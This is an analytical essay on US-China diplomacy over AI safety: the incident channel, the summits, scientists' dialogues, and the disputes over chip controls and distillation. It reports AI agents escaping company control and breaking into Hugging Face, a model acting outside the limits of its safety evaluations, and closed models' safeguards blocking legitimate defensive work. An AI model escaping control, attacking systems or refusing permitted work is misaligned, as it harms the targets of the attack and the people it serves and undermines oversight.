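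On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended such a declaration in 2021. The statement didn't require either country to share technology or give them a way to check each other's compliance. A government could also honour it while using AI to track its rival's missile submarines, which might frighten the rival as much as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch.

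### The New York talks and the incident channel

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed on in Beijing in May 2026. Chow of the South China Morning Post reported that they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

The dialogue began on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

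Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but tariff negotiators were now responsible. This change gave AI a regular place on the agenda but also put it next to the subjects on which the two governments bargain hardest.

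Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). But on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, and they planned another AI dialogue for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

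Such a channel could be very useful even if no research were shared through it. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack. An American official could tell them that the agents had escaped from a company's control and say which addresses to block. The Chinese government could defend the company's network and avoid retaliating, but it would not learn how to keep its own models from escaping.

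Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides can set up a notification system before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. That makes such a system easier to agree on, but agreeing to one is weak evidence of peaceful aims, because a government seeking dominance would also want to avoid an accidental war.

The channel may not work in a crisis. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks such a channel would be easy to set up and could build confidence, but says it is an open question whether the two governments will use it effectively. Lim and Kok add that the channel leaves out the private sector. AI companies will usually be the first to know that one of their models has escaped,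 so a government can pass on a warning quickly only if companies report to it quickly.

### Trump's refusal to "open it up"

Trump publicly opposed closer cooperation while his officials arranged the channel. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Roytburg recounts. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

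Two days later Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. By 2 October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had contrasted his position with the progress at the summit. Trump had also announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies.

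Trump's objection applies much more to research than to warnings. China would learn from an incident report that something has gone wrong, but a method for supervising an advanced model might help China build such a model. A president who wants to protect a lead can therefore accept an incident channel and still withhold most of the research that would put the United States at a disadvantage if shared.

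China's response was milder. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking through the government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He presented the talks as part of a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

### Shenzhen and after

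The closest either government has come to sharing research is a statement in a speech on 10 November, before Bessent travelled to Shenzhen. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He was describing self-protection and mutual understanding, and did not present the exchange as proof that the United States would show restraint.

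Bessent did not say what "best practices" would cover. Officials might compare how long they test a model and who can delay its release, which would reveal little about building a stronger one. Or they might exchange the prompts that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, which could help the recipient improve its models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China repeated in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

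Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He did not mention an exchange of testing practices in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

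As Bessent described it, the military agreement goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether a human is "involved" if an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets that an AI system has chosen. Verification research could help them check compliance with a more precise promise, but there is no public sign that they have begun any together.

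By early December, neither government had published an account of the separate AI dialogue planned for November, and there was no public evidence that anyone had used the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What scientists have exchanged

Researchers have shared far more than their governments have. When American and Chinese scientists write a paper together, they may share code, choose experiments and argue about the results, so they can pass on tacit knowledge as well as a finished method. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that such collaborations across all of AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, when they were 2.5 times as common as those between Britain and China, the next most frequent pair. But they grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth since 2010.

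Those figures cover all of AI, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Co-authors also usually publish their findings, so neither government gets anything that the rest of the world does not. Joint papers show that scientists from the two countries can work together, but, like company papers, they reveal little about either government's intentions.

Senior scientists have also met privately through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving their creators. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai produced statements on preparing for emergencies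 and keeping advanced systems under human control.

These scientists have exchanged judgements about which dangers matter and what governments should do. A shared red line on self-copying gives both sides a reason to build a test for it and a common idea of what the test should measure, though it does not give a Chinese developer the test itself. Having that common idea could save months of argument if governments later wanted to compare results.

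The Singapore Consensus grew out of an April 2025 conference of researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and identifies problems that even competitors might want to work on together. The researchers exchanged a research agenda, which can show what problems a country's scientists consider unsolved but reveals little else.

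The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, rather than a single government laboratory like Britain's institute. It has mainly represented Chinese experts abroad and explained their work. There is no public record of it exchanging safety tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although its members publish research that Americans can read.

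Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself against the attack. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Roytburg reports that Delangue took this as evidence that open models make companies safer. The Chinese government did not have to approve the help or even know about it, so the episode shows how useful open publication can be but not what that government wants.

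### Why Chinese officials suspect containment

Chinese officials have welcomed talks on AI safety but objected to many American proposals for achieving it. The clearest recent example followed an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. He argued that developers should slow down to let safety research catch up, and that this would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

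China's Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to monopolize the AI industry.

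The charge of containment is plausible in this case, since Amodei openly proposed slowing China's progress. But he proposed doing so alongside chip controls and was not offering research. If Washington published a method for detecting deception in a model, Chinese developers could use it without accepting any limit on their work. But if Washington also demanded that Beijing delay any model that failed, Chinese officials could fairly ask whether the delay was the real purpose.

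Beijing's criticism also serves its own interests. Xi wanted looser chip controls from the September summit, and calling the controls an abuse of safety makes them harder to defend. Other countries have adopted the argument. Pakistan, a founding member of an AI organisation that China launched with 29 countries in July, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

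On 16 November a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Beijing would probably raise the same objection to an American offer to share safety research if Washington settled the terms with its allies before approaching China, whatever research the offer contained.

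Some Chinese experts are less suspicious than the state newspapers. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in September that the need for cooperation on AI was growing and that the two countries should build up their dialogue. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, said China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, but he still expected the two countries to cooperate on some common interests.

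Some people in China's AI industry doubt that the most serious warnings apply to them yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also reports that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. American research on these risks could strengthen Xu's argument for speeding up by showing Chinese developers how far behind they are.

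### Why Americans doubt Chinese interest

American sceptics, in turn, suspect that China talks about safety to win concessions, especially access to chips. The Chinese delegation in Geneva used the AI talks to complain about American restrictions, and Xi took the same complaint to Washington. Sceptics can also point out that Xi's language about human control let China present itself as the responsible power while Trump was rejecting new rules.

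The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations for the September summit because recent engagement between the United States and China had "yielded little other than frustration". It argued that the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models, but that talks could still prepare for more serious coordination later.

Other Americans accept that China may be sincere but still think cooperation is too dangerous. A safer China would be little comfort to them if it were also ahead in AI. Shortly before the New York talks, Bessent himself said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the race to argue against heavy regulation at home.

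China has a selfish reason to care about safety. The German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended limits of their safety evaluations, so Chinese developers now have failures of their own to understand. That makes their interest in American methods more believable, but Washington can't infer peaceful aims from it, because a Chinese government that hoped to dominate would also want models that stay under its control.

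### Accusing and restricting the likely recipients

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

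Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. George Chen, who considered the New York talks a success, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings.

The dispute makes sharing safety research harder because the companies that could use it most are the ones Washington accuses. If an American company taught Moonshot how to detect deception in a model, members of Congress could ask why it was helping a company that American intelligence agencies accused of copying its competitors. Distillation can also spread capability without safety, because a developer that collects thousands of good programming answers and no refusals can train a model to program without teaching it what to refuse. Washington could cite this as a reason to share safeguards with the companies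 it accuses, but it has concentrated on stopping the copying.

The other conflicting signal came during the Shenzhen trip. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in those data centres, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

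After the meeting, Bessent explained the new limits by saying that they would curtail remote access and that American laboratories' lead, which they had to keep, was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict with the agreement on military AI, because he said keeping a human involved in a major operation had nothing to do with competition. Beijing's general position is that such restrictions suppress Chinese companies and protect an American monopoly.

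Both arguments can be sincere, and neither shows what Washington would do with a large lead. A security-seeking government that feared Chinese cyberattacks might restrict chips just as a dominance-seeking one would. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington is security-seeking, and that a security-seeking Washington had a 70 per cent chance of adopting the rule and a dominance-seeking one a 95 per cent chance. The rule's adoption should then lower Beijing's estimate that Washington is security-seeking to about 33 per cent.

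If Washington followed the rule with the weak gift from the earlier example, which even a dominance-seeker would make 80 per cent of the time, Beijing's estimate would recover only to about 36 per cent, leaving Beijing less reassured than before either act. The strong gift, which a dominance-seeker would make only 20 per cent of the time, would raise the estimate to about 69 per cent. Reassurance is therefore still possible under chip controls, but it takes a stronger gift. Gorbachev's complaint about milk factories also suggests that Chinese officials will judge any gift by what Washington refuses to sell.

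The rule may also matter more to Chinese developers than anything in a package of safety tests. A Chinese company that lost the computing power it rents abroad might take longer to release its next model. It might use the extra time for testing, or it might skip tests to catch up. To encourage more testing, American officials could offer methods that need little computing power, since a company short of chips has to choose between testing one model and training the next.
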